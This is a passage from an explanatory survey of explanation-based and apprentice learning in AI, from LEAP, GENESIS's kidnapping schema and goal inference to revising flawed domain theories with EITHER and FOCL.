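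The proof shows that the designer's circuit is correct, but not that the designer was right to prefer it. On many chips, an OR gate is a NOR gate followed by an inverter, and an AND gate is a NAND gate followed by an inverter, so the obvious design takes six parts and the designer's takes three. The laws of logic don't cover the number of parts, so the learned rule recommends three NOR gates for every module of this form, even when another part of the chip already computes a ∨ b and c ∨ d and a single AND gate, with two parts, would be enough.

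Once LEAP has learned several correct ways to build a module, it has to choose among them. Mahadevan and colleagues (1993), in *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition*, gave a later version two learning methods. One works from proofs of correctness, as described above. The other learns rules for ranking rival designs and extends LEAP's partial theory of circuit cost. It relies on *determinations*, which are statements that one property determines another, without giving the value. For example, if a gate's type determines its area, a program that learns the area of one NOR gate can conclude that every other NOR gate has the same area. The program gets the general part of the rule from its theory and the missing value from the example.

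In experiments, LEAP learned "a significant subset" of a hand-written rule base for circuits of this kind. This is good evidence that ordinary design steps contain much of the knowledge an expert system needs. However, matching existing rules is an easier test than helping a designer with an unfamiliar circuit, and the experiments also exposed limitations in the program.

### Copying an inefficient expert

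LEAP's designer had a good reason for using NOR gates, even though LEAP couldn't prove it. Other experts may do a job badly. DeJong and Mooney pointed out that a program that does its own planning can use a method that guarantees the best plan its theory allows. A program that explains an observed solution has no such guarantee, because the explanation shows that the expert's steps reach the goal, and wasteful steps can reach it too.

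Segre and DeJong (1985), in *Explanation-based manipulator learning*, described a program that observes the commands given to a robot arm to solve a problem the program can't plan for itself. It works out how the commands achieved the goal and stores a general schema, which lets it solve problems it could not solve before and helps it understand later demonstrations. The finished program, ARMS (Acquiring Robotic Manufacturing Schemata), learned from a single demonstration in simulation how to assemble simple mechanisms, such as a joint on which one part turns. Segre (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning of Generalized Robot Assembly Plans*, presented it as an experiment and as "a medium for discussing issues" in this type of learning. ARMS shows that one demonstration can be enough when the program has the necessary background knowledge, but not how the method would cope with real parts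 that slip or don't quite fit.

Suppose such a robot watches someone assemble a miniature bench by fitting the pegs of piece A into the holes of piece B. The arm has two relevant commands. TRANSLATE moves a piece in a straight line without turning it, and is slow because the robot has to solve the equations for its joints at many points along the way. MOVETO solves them once, for the final position, and lets the piece take any path. The demonstration goes like this:

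1. Grasp piece A.
2. TRANSLATE it straight up.
3. TRANSLATE it until it is above piece B.
4. ROTATE it to match piece B.
5. TRANSLATE it down onto the pegs' holes.

One MOVETO could replace steps 2 to 4, and the robot's domain theory already contains MOVETO's effects. But EBG keeps the structure of the explanation, as it did with the ashtray, so the learned plan repeats every step.

DeJong and Mooney added a stage to their own method to deal with this. Before generalizing, the learner checks whether it already has a more efficient schema for any subgoal in the explanation. If it does, it replaces the expert's steps for that subgoal with the schema. For the bench, the robot puts in the MOVETO but keeps the final downward TRANSLATE, which has to be straight for the pegs to go in.

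This remedy works only where the learner already knows a better way, so a beginner will copy most of an expert's bad habits. It also assumes that the learner's theory includes everything that matters about the step. MOVETO is more efficient because it doesn't specify the path. If a clamp stands between the two pieces and the robot has no rules about collisions, the expert's slow route looks wasteful and the "improved" plan hits the clamp. The learner can't easily tell an inefficient step from one whose purpose it doesn't know.

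### Steps that the learner cannot explain

Some of an expert's steps seem to have no purpose. For example, an air traffic controller may buy coffee while a program is watching. DeJong and Mooney's method drops this step because it doesn't help keep the aircraft apart. That is the right decision here, but the same rule would also drop a step that mattered for a reason missing from the program's theory.

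ODYSSEUS, which David Wilkins and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, makes the opposite assumption. It watches a physician diagnose a patient, and when it cannot explain why the physician asked a question, it treats this as a sign of a gap in its own medical knowledge. It can do this because it stores the general strategy of diagnosis separately from the facts of medicine. One rule in the strategy might be that a physician who suspects a disease asks about findings that would count for or against it.

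Suppose the physician is considering meningitis and asks whether light hurts the patient's eyes. ODYSSEUS looks for a chain of reasoning that leads to this question. It has the strategy rule and meningitis as a current hypothesis, but no rule that connects meningitis with sensitivity to light. Adding one would complete the explanation, so "Sensitivity to light is evidence for meningitis" becomes a candidate rule.

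A completed explanation is weak evidence that the rule is true. The physician may have been thinking of migraine, or may ask everyone the same question. ODYSSEUS therefore checks a candidate rule against other evidence, such as a library of solved cases, before accepting it. Wilkins reported in 1988 that rules learned in this way improved an expert system's diagnoses of meningitis and related illnesses. The improvement depends on the strategy rules, which the program uses to decide what is missing. If they misdescribe how physicians work, ODYSSEUS will look for the gap in the wrong place. Repairing faulty theories in general is a larger problem that occupied much of the field.

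A program can also learn from the order of an expert's steps. Donoho and Wilkins (1994), in *Exploiting the Ordering of Observed Problem-solving Steps for Knowledge Base Refinement*, asked what this order adds to a program's knowledge in classification problems such as diagnosis. Two physicians may collect the same ten facts and reach the same conclusion, but if one asks about a stiff neck first, she probably expects that answer to narrow the possibilities the most. If the program gives a stiff neck little weight, that is a reason to recheck its rules.

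### Habits without a theory

Most decisions about scheduling meetings can't be explained by general rules. No set of rules implies, for example, that a particular professor will see students for an hour and visitors for thirty minutes. When Mitchell and others built a calendar assistant in the early 1990s, they had it learn by watching its user, as earlier apprentice systems had, but without using proofs.

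The Calendar Apprentice (CAP) suggests a length, place, day and time for each new meeting. The user accepts the suggestion or types something else, and either response becomes a training example. Each night the program searches recent examples for features, such as the attendee's position or department, that predict the user's choices, and revises its rules. This is similarity-based learning, so CAP needs many meetings to learn from, whereas LEAP needed only one circuit.

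In 1994 Mitchell and colleagues summarized about five user-years of experience with CAP, during which it had learned several thousand rules. Its suggestions were useful as defaults but often wrong. They became less accurate at the start of a semester, when users' routines changed, and improved again as new examples came in. CAP could learn that a professor kept Tuesday mornings free, but not why. With the reason, it might have predicted that the reason would no longer apply when the timetable changed. Because CAP's rules leave out such reasons, they are also poor evidence about a person's goals.

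### Learning from instructions

A teacher can explain what an expert working silently leaves out. Scott Huffman and John Laird built Instructo-Soar, described in 1995, to learn from typed instructions. It controls a simulated robot with an arm, in a setting with blocks and a few other objects, and uses Soar's chunking to store what it learns.

Suppose the instructor types "Pick up the red block" and the program has no procedure for picking things up. It prompts the instructor, who takes it through the steps: move to the table, move the arm above the block, lower the arm, close the hand, raise the arm. The program carries out the steps and memorizes them, but it cannot yet explain them because it has no description of what picking up should achieve. It then compares the situation before and after, guesses that the goal is for the hand to hold the raised block, and checks the guess with the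 instructor.

The next time the program has to pick something up, it recalls the steps and simulates them. It now has a goal, so it can work out which facts each step needed to reach that goal. Lowering the arm helped because the open hand was above the block, and the block's colour played no part. Soar turns each of these results into a general rule, so the program can then pick up a block of another colour without help.

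Huffman and Laird identified four things a program can do when it cannot explain an instruction:

- It can wait. This is how Instructo-Soar deals with the first lesson in picking up.
- It can guess the missing knowledge. If the instructor types that the way to turn on the light is to push the button, and the program doesn't know what the button does, it can infer that pushing it turns on the light.
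- It can ask the instructor for more information.
- It can give up on an explanation and learn the instruction as it stands.

Whether the instructor gives a reason affects how far the lesson extends. Suppose the instructor forbids the robot to grasp red blocks, and the program requests a reason because it has no information that grasping them is harmful. If the instructor answers that red blocks are explosive, the program can complete its explanation and learn to avoid grasping anything explosive, whatever its colour. If the instructor replies "Trust me", it learns only to avoid grasping red blocks.

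Later researchers called this approach *interactive task learning*. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) applied it to a real robot arm on a table top. Their Soar program learned new words together with the objects, relations and actions that the words referred to. It asked for instruction when it didn't know something, so the instructor didn't have to guess which lessons it needed. Mohan and Laird then treated learning whole tasks as a form of explanation-based learning in which the instructor supplies parts of the explanation. The program has to learn what counts as finishing a task and how to break the task into smaller ones, and it generalizes quickly by combining the instructions with its domain knowledge.

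These programs could process only a limited range of English, and language models have removed much of that restriction. VAL, which Lane Lawley and Christopher MacLellan presented in 2024, uses a GPT model for narrow jobs such as matching a user's phrase to one of the program's existing actions. It stores the tasks it learns in a form people can read and correct. Most people who taught it in a video game succeeded, using wording that felt natural to them.

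A language model can also supply missing knowledge, but it can make failures of explanation harder to detect, and the older systems depended on detecting them. ODYSSEUS learned from questions it could not explain, and Instructo-Soar used such failures to decide when to ask why. A language model can nearly always produce a plausible reason for a step, so a program that relies on one may not detect gaps in its own knowledge. In 2024, James Kirk, Robert Wray and Laird addressed this by having a Soar program check the model's answers. When the program needs to determine where an object belongs in a kitchen, for instance, it prompts the model for many possible answers. It rejects any that use words outside its vocabulary, refer to objects that aren't there or require something the robot cannot do, and prompts the model to repair them. The robot completed 77 to 94 per cent of its tasks without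 a person's help, and all of them when a person could approve or reject the remaining answers.

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2025), Zora Wang and colleagues gave a language model records of people using websites and asked it to extract reusable routines, with labels such as "product name" in place of what people had typed. On a test of web tasks, an agent with these routines chose about a quarter more steps correctly than the best comparable agent without them. The aim is close to that of ARMS, but the model decides what to generalize by judgement, with no proof that the generalized routine will still work.

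*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, a second 2025 paper by Wang and others, adds a check by having an agent run each routine before keeping it. The agent writes the routine as a short program, based on a task it has completed itself. Agents that did this succeeded more often than agents that stored routines as text. A successful run is a narrower test than LEAP's proof. If a routine for buying a shirt always picks the first size on the list, it will pass whenever that size is the right one, and the run won't show that its success depended on the order of the list.

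## Understanding stories by explaining what characters want

A learning apprentice starts with its expert's goal, because the job sets it, but a reader of a story often has to work out what an action is for. Correira's *Computing Story Trees* gives an example. John wants to marry Mary, but she refuses. He threatens to foreclose the mortgage on the house where her sick father lives, and the story ends with "They were married in June." To understand who "they" are and why Mary changed her mind, a reader has to know what people use threats for and how daughters feel about their fathers.

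### Actions, plans and goals

In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and Robert Abelson argued that readers follow a story by fitting its events into what they know about ordinary life. Some of this knowledge consists of scripts, which are standard sequences of events such as a meal in a restaurant. Someone who reads that a customer ordered fish and left a large tip assumes that she ate the fish, because the script puts eating between ordering and tipping.

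No script covers John's threat. For cases like this, Schank and Abelson proposed plans, which are general ways of achieving a goal. A person who wants something from someone else can ask for it, give reasons, offer a bargain or make a threat. A reader who knows these methods can recognize John's threat as a way of getting Mary to marry him.

Robert Wilensky, a student of Schank's, put this idea into a program called PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism) in 1978. When PAM reads about an action, it looks for a plan that could include the action, then a goal the plan could serve, and then a reason the character would have that goal. In one story, Willa is hungry, picks up the Michelin guide and gets into her car. PAM connects her hunger to the guide. Hunger gives her the goal of eating, and one plan for eating is to go to a restaurant, which requires knowing where one is. Getting into the car fits the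 same plan, since she also has to get there.

PAM could only use plans that Wilensky had given it. *Learning Schemata for Natural Language Processing* (Mooney and DeJong, 1985) describes GENESIS, a program that explains stories in much the same way but can also learn new plans. It learns a new plan when a character achieves an interesting goal by a method new to the program.

### The kidnapping story

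GENESIS's best-known story is about a kidnapping. Mary's father, Fred, is a millionaire. John approaches Mary, who is wearing blue jeans, points a gun at her and tells her to get into his car. He drives her to his hotel and locks her in his room. He then calls Fred, says he is holding Mary, and offers to release her if Fred gives him $250,000 at Trenos, a restaurant. Fred pays, and John lets Mary go.

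Before it read the story, GENESIS had schemata for threatening, capturing and bargaining, but not for kidnapping. It explains the gun as part of a threat, the threat as a way to get Mary into the car, and the drive as a way to lock her up. Together these actions make up a capture. Capturing Mary doesn't bring John any money, but it gives him something to offer Fred in a bargain. In simplified form, the explanation is:

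```
John has $250,000
└── John bargains with Fred: Mary's release for the money
    ├── John is holding Mary captive
    │   └── John captures Mary
    ├── Fred believes that John is holding Mary captive
    │   └── John telephones Fred
    ├── Fred can pay $250,000
    │   └── Fred is a millionaire
    ├── Fred would rather have Mary back than keep the money
    │   └── Fred is close to Mary
    │       └── Fred is Mary's father
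    └── John wants the money more than he wants to hold Mary
```

The last branch is John's motive, which GENESIS has to infer because John says only that he wants Mary to get into his car. But the schema for a bargain includes the mental states that lead people to make one, and each side has to prefer what it gets to what it gives up.

GENESIS then generalizes the explanation, as DeJong and Mooney described in their reply to Mitchell and colleagues. It first removes the detail about the jeans, the only fact in the story that doesn't help John get the money. Next, it removes the details of any step that fits a schema it already has. The gun helped John capture Mary, but he could have used a knife or tricked her into entering the hotel, and the schema for capturing covers all these methods. Finally, it removes facts that matter only because a more general fact follows from them. These steps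 reduce the network from 36 nodes to 16.

| In the story | In the learned schema |
|---|---|
| Mary's blue jeans | Nothing |
| The gun, the car and the locked hotel room | One character captures a person |
| The telephone call | The captor informs a second character |
| Fred is Mary's father | The second character has a close relationship with the captive |
| Fred's $250,000 | The second character has something valuable |

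The new schema lets GENESIS understand stories that leave out most of the events. *Integrated Learning of Words and their Underlying Concepts* (Mooney, 1987) gives an example in which Steve kidnaps Mike's daughter, Valerie, and Mike pays him $30,000. The story omits the capture, demand and release. GENESIS could not have explained Mike's payment before it learned the schema, but afterwards it treats the payment as his side of a bargain for Valerie.

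The program also needs a meaning for the word "kidnap", which it learned from a longer version of the first story, in which Fred tells his wife that someone has kidnapped Mary. Since Fred and Mary both had roles in the schema GENESIS had just learned, it inferred that Fred was summing up the whole episode. It learned "ransom" from its place in the bargain, as a valuable item that goes to the kidnapper. Such inferences can be wrong. If the story had called the money "moolah", GENESIS would have given that word the same meaning and predicted a kidnapping the next time the word appeared. It stops making this prediction as soon as a story with "moolah" turns out to be about something else. Mooney thought this was too strict, because a useful association should survive one counterexample.

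GENESIS also learned schemata for burning down a building to collect the insurance, murdering someone to inherit, and trapping men who solicit by having a police officer pose as a prostitute. *Schema Acquisition from One Example* (Ahn, Mooney and colleagues, 1987) lists these schemata and reports experiments in which people also learned an unfamiliar plan from one story.

### How general a schema should be

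Mooney's program calls its new kidnapping schema CaptureBargain, after its two main parts. The program already had schemas for both parts, so it could have classified the story as a bargain and learned nothing. But bargains include the sale of a bicycle, so a reader who knows only that Mike made a bargain with Steve has no reason to think that Steve was holding anyone. CaptureBargain covers fewer stories, but it lets the reader infer more about each one.

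A useful level lies between the two. A thief who steals a painting and offers to return it for money is using John's method, because he takes control of something its owner values and sells it back. CaptureBargain doesn't cover the thief, since the captive has to be a person. To reach the broader schema, GENESIS would need a general rule about controlling things that other people want, just as it needed a general term for communication before it could drop the telephone. CaptureBargain is also too narrow because it requires a close relationship between the payer and the captive, which leaves out a company that ransoms an employee to protect its reputation.

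People seem to store some of this knowledge at the more general level. Galambos and Black (1981), in *Why Do We Do What We Do?*, sorted the reasons people give for actions in routine events. Some actions make a later action possible, some satisfy the main goal of the event, and some have a reason outside the event. They took the outside reasons as a sign that people store those actions with something broader than the event. A diner pays the bill for the same reason she pays in a shop, so the knowledge that explains it probably concerns buying in general.

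Michael Pazzani's program OCCAM, which he began to describe in 1985, instead built narrower schemata from several stories. After reading several stories about infants held for ransom, it made a special schema for kidnapping infants. Comparing the stories shows that the victims were all infants, and OCCAM's background knowledge explains why a kidnapper would choose an infant, who can't identify him afterwards. If the victims had also all been blond, a program that relied on similarities alone would have added hair colour to the schema. OCCAM would leave it out because it prefers features that it can explain. When it has no relevant knowledge, it uses the regularities to build new causal rules.

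Pazzani also gave OCCAM accounts of economic sanctions. In 1980 the United States refused to sell grain to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan, so the Soviet Union bought it from Argentina at a higher price. From cases like this OCCAM learned that sanctions tend to fail when the target can afford to pay another supplier more. Sanctions resemble a kidnapping, since one side withholds something to get what it wants from the other. Unlike the Soviet Union, though, Fred had no alternative, because he could get his daughter back only from John.

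### From an action to a goal

GENESIS's proof shows that John's actions got him the money. That he *wanted* the money is a further conclusion, and it depends on several premises:

1. John offers to release Mary for $250,000.
2. If Fred accepts, John will have the money.
3. John believes this.
4. John makes the offer for the sake of some result that he expects from it.
5. Of the results he expects, the money best accounts for the offer.

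Therefore, John wants the money.

The story supplies the first premise, and the schema for bargains supplies the second. GENESIS has to assume the third. For example, its network contains John's belief that Fred is Mary's father, although the story never mentions what John believes. The fourth premise fails if John acts out of habit or if someone else is forcing him. The fifth compares possible goals, and proving that an action has a certain effect can't establish it. This kind of reasoning, from a fact to its best explanation, is called *abduction*. Its conclusions can be wrong even when every fact in the story is true.

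The fifth premise is weakest when an action fits two goals. One of Correira's rules lists four ways for a couple to get a child: conceive, adopt, steal or buy one. A man who kidnaps an infant may therefore want either a ransom or the child. The reader can't tell which until the story shows whether he calls the parents to demand a ransom.

Readers often settle on one goal even when a story fits several. Owens, Bower and Black (1979) opened one version of a story with a few lines about a woman who thinks she is pregnant and wonders how to tell the professor she has been seeing. Students who read it assumed she was having an unhappy affair, but the lines would fit equally well if she were happily married and had to cancel a television interview with the professor. In another version, the main character is Jack, whose football coach will let him play only if he gains weight. Both characters then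 go to the doctor and step on the scales, and readers infer a different goal for the same visit in each version.

A character can also be mistaken. Suppose John captures the wrong girl while Mary is safe at home. Fred has no reason to accept the offer, so the plan fails, but John still wants the money. GENESIS learns from plans that succeed, so it would have nothing to generalize here. A reader can still explain John's actions as a plan that would have worked if his beliefs had been true, which requires keeping his beliefs separate from the facts.

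Deception is harder, because a deceiver chooses actions that fit a goal he doesn't have. If Mary and John had planned the kidnapping together to split her father's money, the events in the story could have been the same. GENESIS would correctly infer that John wants the money but wrongly infer that Mary is a captive. The program could learn a deceptive plan once a story had revealed it, as its schema of a police officer posing as a prostitute shows. But when the next such story begins, GENESIS has two explanations for the officer's behaviour, and the opening lines don't show which is correct.

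### Coherence and probability

GENESIS needs a way to choose when several explanations fit. Hwee Tou Ng and Mooney argued in 1990 that the obvious method, preferring the explanation with the fewest assumptions, often picks the wrong one. One of their examples is the text "John was happy. The exam was easy." A reader naturally concludes that John took the exam and passed, but it takes fewer assumptions to suppose that John is an optimist and that the exam has nothing to do with him.

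They proposed to prefer the explanation that best ties the observations together. If an explanation has N nodes and accounts for l observations, and Nᵢⱼ is the number of nodes that lead to both observation i and observation j, then

coherence = (sum of Nᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (N × l(l − 1)/2)

Suppose that to explain John's happiness by the exam, the reader has to assume that he took it, that he wanted to pass and that it was easy. Together, these assumptions imply that he passed and was happy. The explanation therefore has five nodes. One of them, the easy exam, is an observation that also leads to his happiness.

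| Explanation | Assumptions | Nodes | Nodes leading to both observations | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is an optimist | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| John passed an easy exam | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

Ng and Mooney presented evidence that coherence is a better guide than simplicity for understanding texts, and they later tested their program, ACCEL, on 50 short narratives. Their coherence measure does not account for how common each goal is, so a bizarre plot that connects every sentence can score higher than two ordinary events that happened on the same day.

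Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman used probability instead. For each text, their program built a network of possible plans, with probabilities for each plan and for the actions it might lead to. Suppose, with invented figures, that among people who point a gun at a stranger, robbers outnumber kidnappers by 100 to 1. Half of the kidnappers order the victim into a car, but only one robber in 200 does. Once the victim is ordered into a car, robbery and kidnapping are equally likely, because 100 × 1/200 equals 1 × 1/2. If a fifth of those kidnappers then drive to a hotel, but only one in a hundred of those robbers does, the drive makes kidnapping 20 times as likely as robbery.

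The probabilities are hard to estimate, and they differ between stories and life. In 1989 Charniak and Goldman pointed out that people jump to conclusions about plans more readily when they read, and attributed this to the author's choice of what to mention. Most ropes have no part in any plot, but a rope that an author mentions probably does. A program that has learned to infer goals from stories may therefore attribute too much purpose to what people actually do.

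### Inverse planning

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009) derived some of these probabilities from a theory of planning. They assumed that people mostly take efficient routes to their goals, with occasional lapses. A planner can then work out how likely each action would be for each goal, and Bayes's rule reverses the calculation:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

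The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a figure on a grid is heading either for A, five squares above it, or for B, seven squares to its right, and it steps up. It is now four squares from A and eight from B, whereas a step right would have left it six squares from each. If the probability of a step falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each extra square it leaves between the figure and its goal, a figure heading for A steps up with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and one heading for B does so with probability 0.12. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the figure is heading for A is now 0.88.

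Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with three possible goals and asked them, partway through, to judge which goal it had. Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a gap. Going around a solid wall is the shortest route to something behind it, but a figure that ignores a gap and goes around probably wants something else. The best version of their model, which let the figure change its goal on the way, correlated with people's judgements at above 0.9. In another experiment, in which the figure made repeated journeys through the same intermediate point, a version with subgoals did better.

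This is much stronger evidence than a program explaining a few stories to its designer's satisfaction, but the setting is also far simpler, since the possible goals were marked on the screen and the figure could see the whole maze.

Baker, Tenenbaum and others studied mistaken beliefs in 2017. A student looking for lunch sees a Korean food truck, walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and comes back to eat Korean food. People usually infer that he wanted a third truck, which sells Mexican food, and thought it might be behind the building. Their model reached the same conclusion by inferring his beliefs and desires together, although he never got what he wanted and no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

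### Language models

In all of these systems, a researcher had to supply the possible goals. A language model can propose goals for almost any text because it has learned from a vast number of stories and descriptions of people. Recent tests show that it may still choose the wrong goal.

In 2025 Haojun Shi and colleagues published MuMA-ToM, a set of 900 multiple-choice questions about household scenes presented in video and text. In a typical scene, one person asks where something is, another answers, and the first goes to look. If the object isn't there, the second person may have been mistaken or trying to get in the way. The questions are about what people believe, whether they are trying to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. Each has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

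| | All questions | Questions about goals |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| LIMP | 76.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4% | 43.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest overall score among the general-purpose models. LIMP, the researchers' own system, also uses such models, but only to describe the scene and estimate how likely each action would be given a combination of goal and belief. It then chooses the combination that best predicts what the people did, a method called inverse planning. The comparison suggests that much of the general-purpose models' difficulty lay in weighing beliefs and goals together. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

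Novels provide a different test because their characters' goals depend on hundreds of pages of history. Chulun Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,035 questions about what characters in classic novels believe, intend, feel and want. Language models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did notably worse than people who had read the books, although the novels were probably in the models' training data. The same people did far worse on novels they had not read, even when given the relevant passage.

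## Incomplete, intractable and wrong domain theories

GENESIS could explain the kidnapping only because it already had rules about threats, captures and bargains. Most of the programs described so far also depend on having good rules. Mitchell and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the rules are good in chess and circuit design, but not in most real-world learning tasks. They noted that a domain theory can be incomplete, intractable or inconsistent. It can also be wrong. These faults need different repairs, and a learner cannot detect all of them from its own proofs.

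### Gaps, endless searches and contradictions

A theory is *incomplete* if it lacks facts or rules that a proof needs. Suppose the goal concept is "stocks that double within a year", and the training example is a stock that did. No theory of economics can prove that it had to, so EBG learns nothing. The learner can tell that something is missing, because it knows that the example belongs to the concept but cannot prove it. When it cannot prove that a new stock will double, it cannot tell whether the theory has a gap or the stock will not double.

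Even a weak theory helps a little, because a learner could use it to decide which features to compare across many stocks. It suggests that a company's cash on hand may be relevant and that its president's middle initial is not. The learner would have no proof of the conclusions it drew from such a comparison.

A gap in the domain theory can also leave the learner with too many explanations. In *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, Rajamoney and DeJong (1987) describe a program that observes a heated mixture of alcohol and water while an unknown liquid collects in a second, cold container. The theory covers boiling, pressure and condensation, but not which liquid boils first. The program therefore builds three explanations, in which the alcohol boils off, the water boils off, or both boil off together because their boiling points are equal. The process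 is worth learning only if it separates the liquids, so the program has to determine which explanation is right. Rajamoney and DeJong proposed that it design an experiment to do so, such as testing the collected liquid or measuring the two boiling points.

The experiment can only choose among explanations the program already has. Alcohol boils at about 78 °C and water at 100 °C, but the vapour from a boiling mixture contains both, with a larger share of alcohol than the liquid had. A program that found both in the second container would pick the third explanation and wrongly conclude that they boil at the same temperature.

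A theory is *intractable* if it implies the answer but the proof takes too long to find. The rules of chess determine whether moving the king's pawn two squares is a good opening for White. But to prove that it leads to a win or a draw, the learner would have to consider every reply Black could make at each turn. The two players can make their first moves in 400 ways, and their first three moves each in more than 119 million ways. The learner can detect that it has run out of time, but not whether a proof exists. Rajamoney and DeJong distinguished this problem, in which there are too many paths to search, from one in which the proof has too many small steps, as it would if a learner tried to explain safe stacking from quantum physics.

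A theory is *inconsistent* if it implies contradictory statements, as the stacking theory does. An end table with a volume of 4 and a density of 0.5 weighs 2 by the volume rule and 5 by the default rule, so a box that weighs 3 is both lighter and heavier than the table. The learner detects the contradiction only if it builds both proofs, and EBG needs only one. The repair may be to remove a false rule or to add a missing one. Here the theory lacks a rule that limits the default weight to tables whose volume or density is unknown.

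Some theories can explain almost anything. Suppose a theory of voting in Congress has one rule that members from farming states support farm subsidies and another that opponents of public spending reject them. It can then explain either vote by a member who fits both descriptions. Michael Lebowitz's program UNIMEM first searched voting records for regularities, such as midwestern members voting for farm subsidies. It then tried to explain those regularities, so the records rather than the theory determined which explanations it tried to build.

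### A cup with the handle of a pail

An *incorrect* theory is harder to detect, because its proofs succeed and their conclusions are false. The field's standard example comes from ANALOGY, a 1983 program by Patrick Winston and others that learned what cups look like. Its designers gave it a description of one cup and the definition by function that Mitchell and colleagues later borrowed for their vision system. Instead of general rules, ANALOGY had descriptions of familiar objects with notes on what causes what. Ellman sets out how it explained the cup:

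| What a cup must be | Familiar object | Reason taken from that object |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Brick | It has a flat bottom |
| An open vessel | Bowl | It has a hollow that points upward |
| Liftable | Suitcase | It is light, and a person can grasp it by its handle |

The program concluded that a light object with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup.

DeJong and Mooney's cup with a suitcase handle is a counterexample to this rule. Its handle arches over the top like a pail's, so nobody can drink from it while holding the handle, but this "pail-cup" meets every condition in the rule. ANALOGY's rule allows exceptions for objects that turn out not to be stable, liftable, graspable or open vessels. The pail-cup has all four properties, so none of these exceptions applies.

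The definition also leaves out drinking, which is what a cup is for. DeJong and Mooney argued that adding it would not solve the problem, because the requirements interact. This cup can meet each requirement on its own, yet the way a person lifts it prevents drinking. The suitcase example did not have this problem because a suitcase's handle does not interfere with its use. A more powerful program could check every requirement against every other before accepting a proof, but it would spend most of its time ruling out conflicts that rarely happen.

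They proposed to keep the simple theory and learn from its failures. With the pail-cup, the reasoning runs backwards:

1. Someone tries to drink from the pail-cup and cannot.
2. The hand is between the mouth and the opening.
3. The hand is there because it is holding the handle, which runs over the opening.
4. The original proof used the handle in only one step, to show that the object is liftable.

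The learner should therefore narrow that step, for instance by requiring a handle that leaves the opening clear. It has no reason to change the conditions about weight or the flat bottom, because they did not contribute to the failure.

To diagnose the failure, the learner needs knowledge that the cup rule left out, such as the fact that a hand takes up space. Without it, the learner could detect that its prediction had failed but not explain why. A learner that never encounters a pail-cup will keep using the faulty rule. In 1986, DeJong and Mooney knew of no program that refined a concept this way.

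### Approximating on purpose

A learner may choose an incorrect theory because the correct one is intractable. Chess players rely on rules such as "the king is safe if many friendly pieces surround it", which is often true and quick to check. Mitchell and colleagues left open how a program could find such rules and judge when to trust them.

*Approximate Theory Formation* (1988) proposed adding simplifying assumptions to the exact theory, then using explanations of a teacher's examples to search for the most accurate of the resulting theories. In the game of hearts, for example, a card's exact chance of taking a trick depends on how the unseen cards lie in three hands. One approximation makes the chance depend only on the card's rank, and a cruder one gives every card the same chance. If the teacher plays the seven under the eight and keeps the queen, the first approximation can explain why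 the seven was the safer card. The second gives no reason to prefer either card, so the learner can reject it.

Steve Chien's 1987 method starts with a simple theory and refines it when it fails. A program that has recorded its assumptions can check those first when a prediction fails, whereas a learner with an ordinary incorrect theory may have to check every rule.

### Revising rules from many mistakes

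EITHER, which Dirk Ourston and Raymond Mooney developed around 1990, revises a theory using labelled examples. Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, describe it as combining deduction, abduction and induction. Deduction shows which examples the rules misclassify, abduction finds the missing conditions that would have completed a failed proof, and induction learns replacements from the examples.

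Suppose EITHER starts with the cup rules and these four objects, all of them light, hollow and flat-bottomed:

| Object | Handle | Shape | Is it a cup? | Do the rules prove it is a cup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic mug | At the side | Straight | Yes | Yes |
| Styrofoam cup | None | Conical | Yes | No |
| Salad bowl | None | Wide | No | No |
| Pail-cup | Over the top | Straight | No | Yes |

The rules are too narrow to prove that the styrofoam cup is a cup. The proof would succeed if the cup had a handle, so EITHER tries dropping the handle condition. But the rules would then also classify the salad bowl as a cup, so EITHER keeps the old rule and learns a new one from the examples, such as "a light, conical object is liftable".

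The rules are too broad, because they also prove that the pail-cup is a cup. EITHER could block this false proof by deleting one of the rules it uses, but that would also block the mug's proof, which uses the same rules. It therefore compares the two objects and adds a condition that separates them, here that the handle is at the side. If the mug were also blue and the pail-cup red, colour would separate them equally well, and EITHER would need more examples to choose between the two conditions. DeJong and Mooney's learner would not need them, because it could explain why the handle mattered.

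EITHER looks for small changes to the domain theory, which makes sense if the original is nearly right. Its revised rules remain readable. Mooney and Shavlik report that it improved the diagnosis of soybean diseases.

### Letting the theory compete with the data

FOCL, by Michael Pazzani and Dennis Kibler, treats the domain theory as a source of suggestions. It builds a rule by adding conditions that help separate examples from non-examples. At each step it adds either a single feature, as an ordinary similarity-based program would, or a group of conditions from the theory, whichever scores better on the data.

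Suppose there are 10 cups among 30 objects. FOCL scores each candidate by the number of cups it covers, multiplied by the gain in information about whether a covered object is a cup:

gain = p × [log₂(p / (p + n)) − log₂(10/30)]

Here p is the number of cups the candidate covers and n the number of other objects.

| Candidate | Cups covered | Others covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is light | 10 | 12 | 4.5 |
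| Has a handle | 6 | 4 | 5.1 |
| All four conditions from the theory | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |

FOCL takes the theory's conditions and then looks for one more to exclude the remaining object, perhaps a pail-cup. It has to start a new rule for the four cups without handles, and it relies on the data because nothing in the theory covers them. A bad theory does limited harm because conditions taken from it usually score worse than ordinary features.

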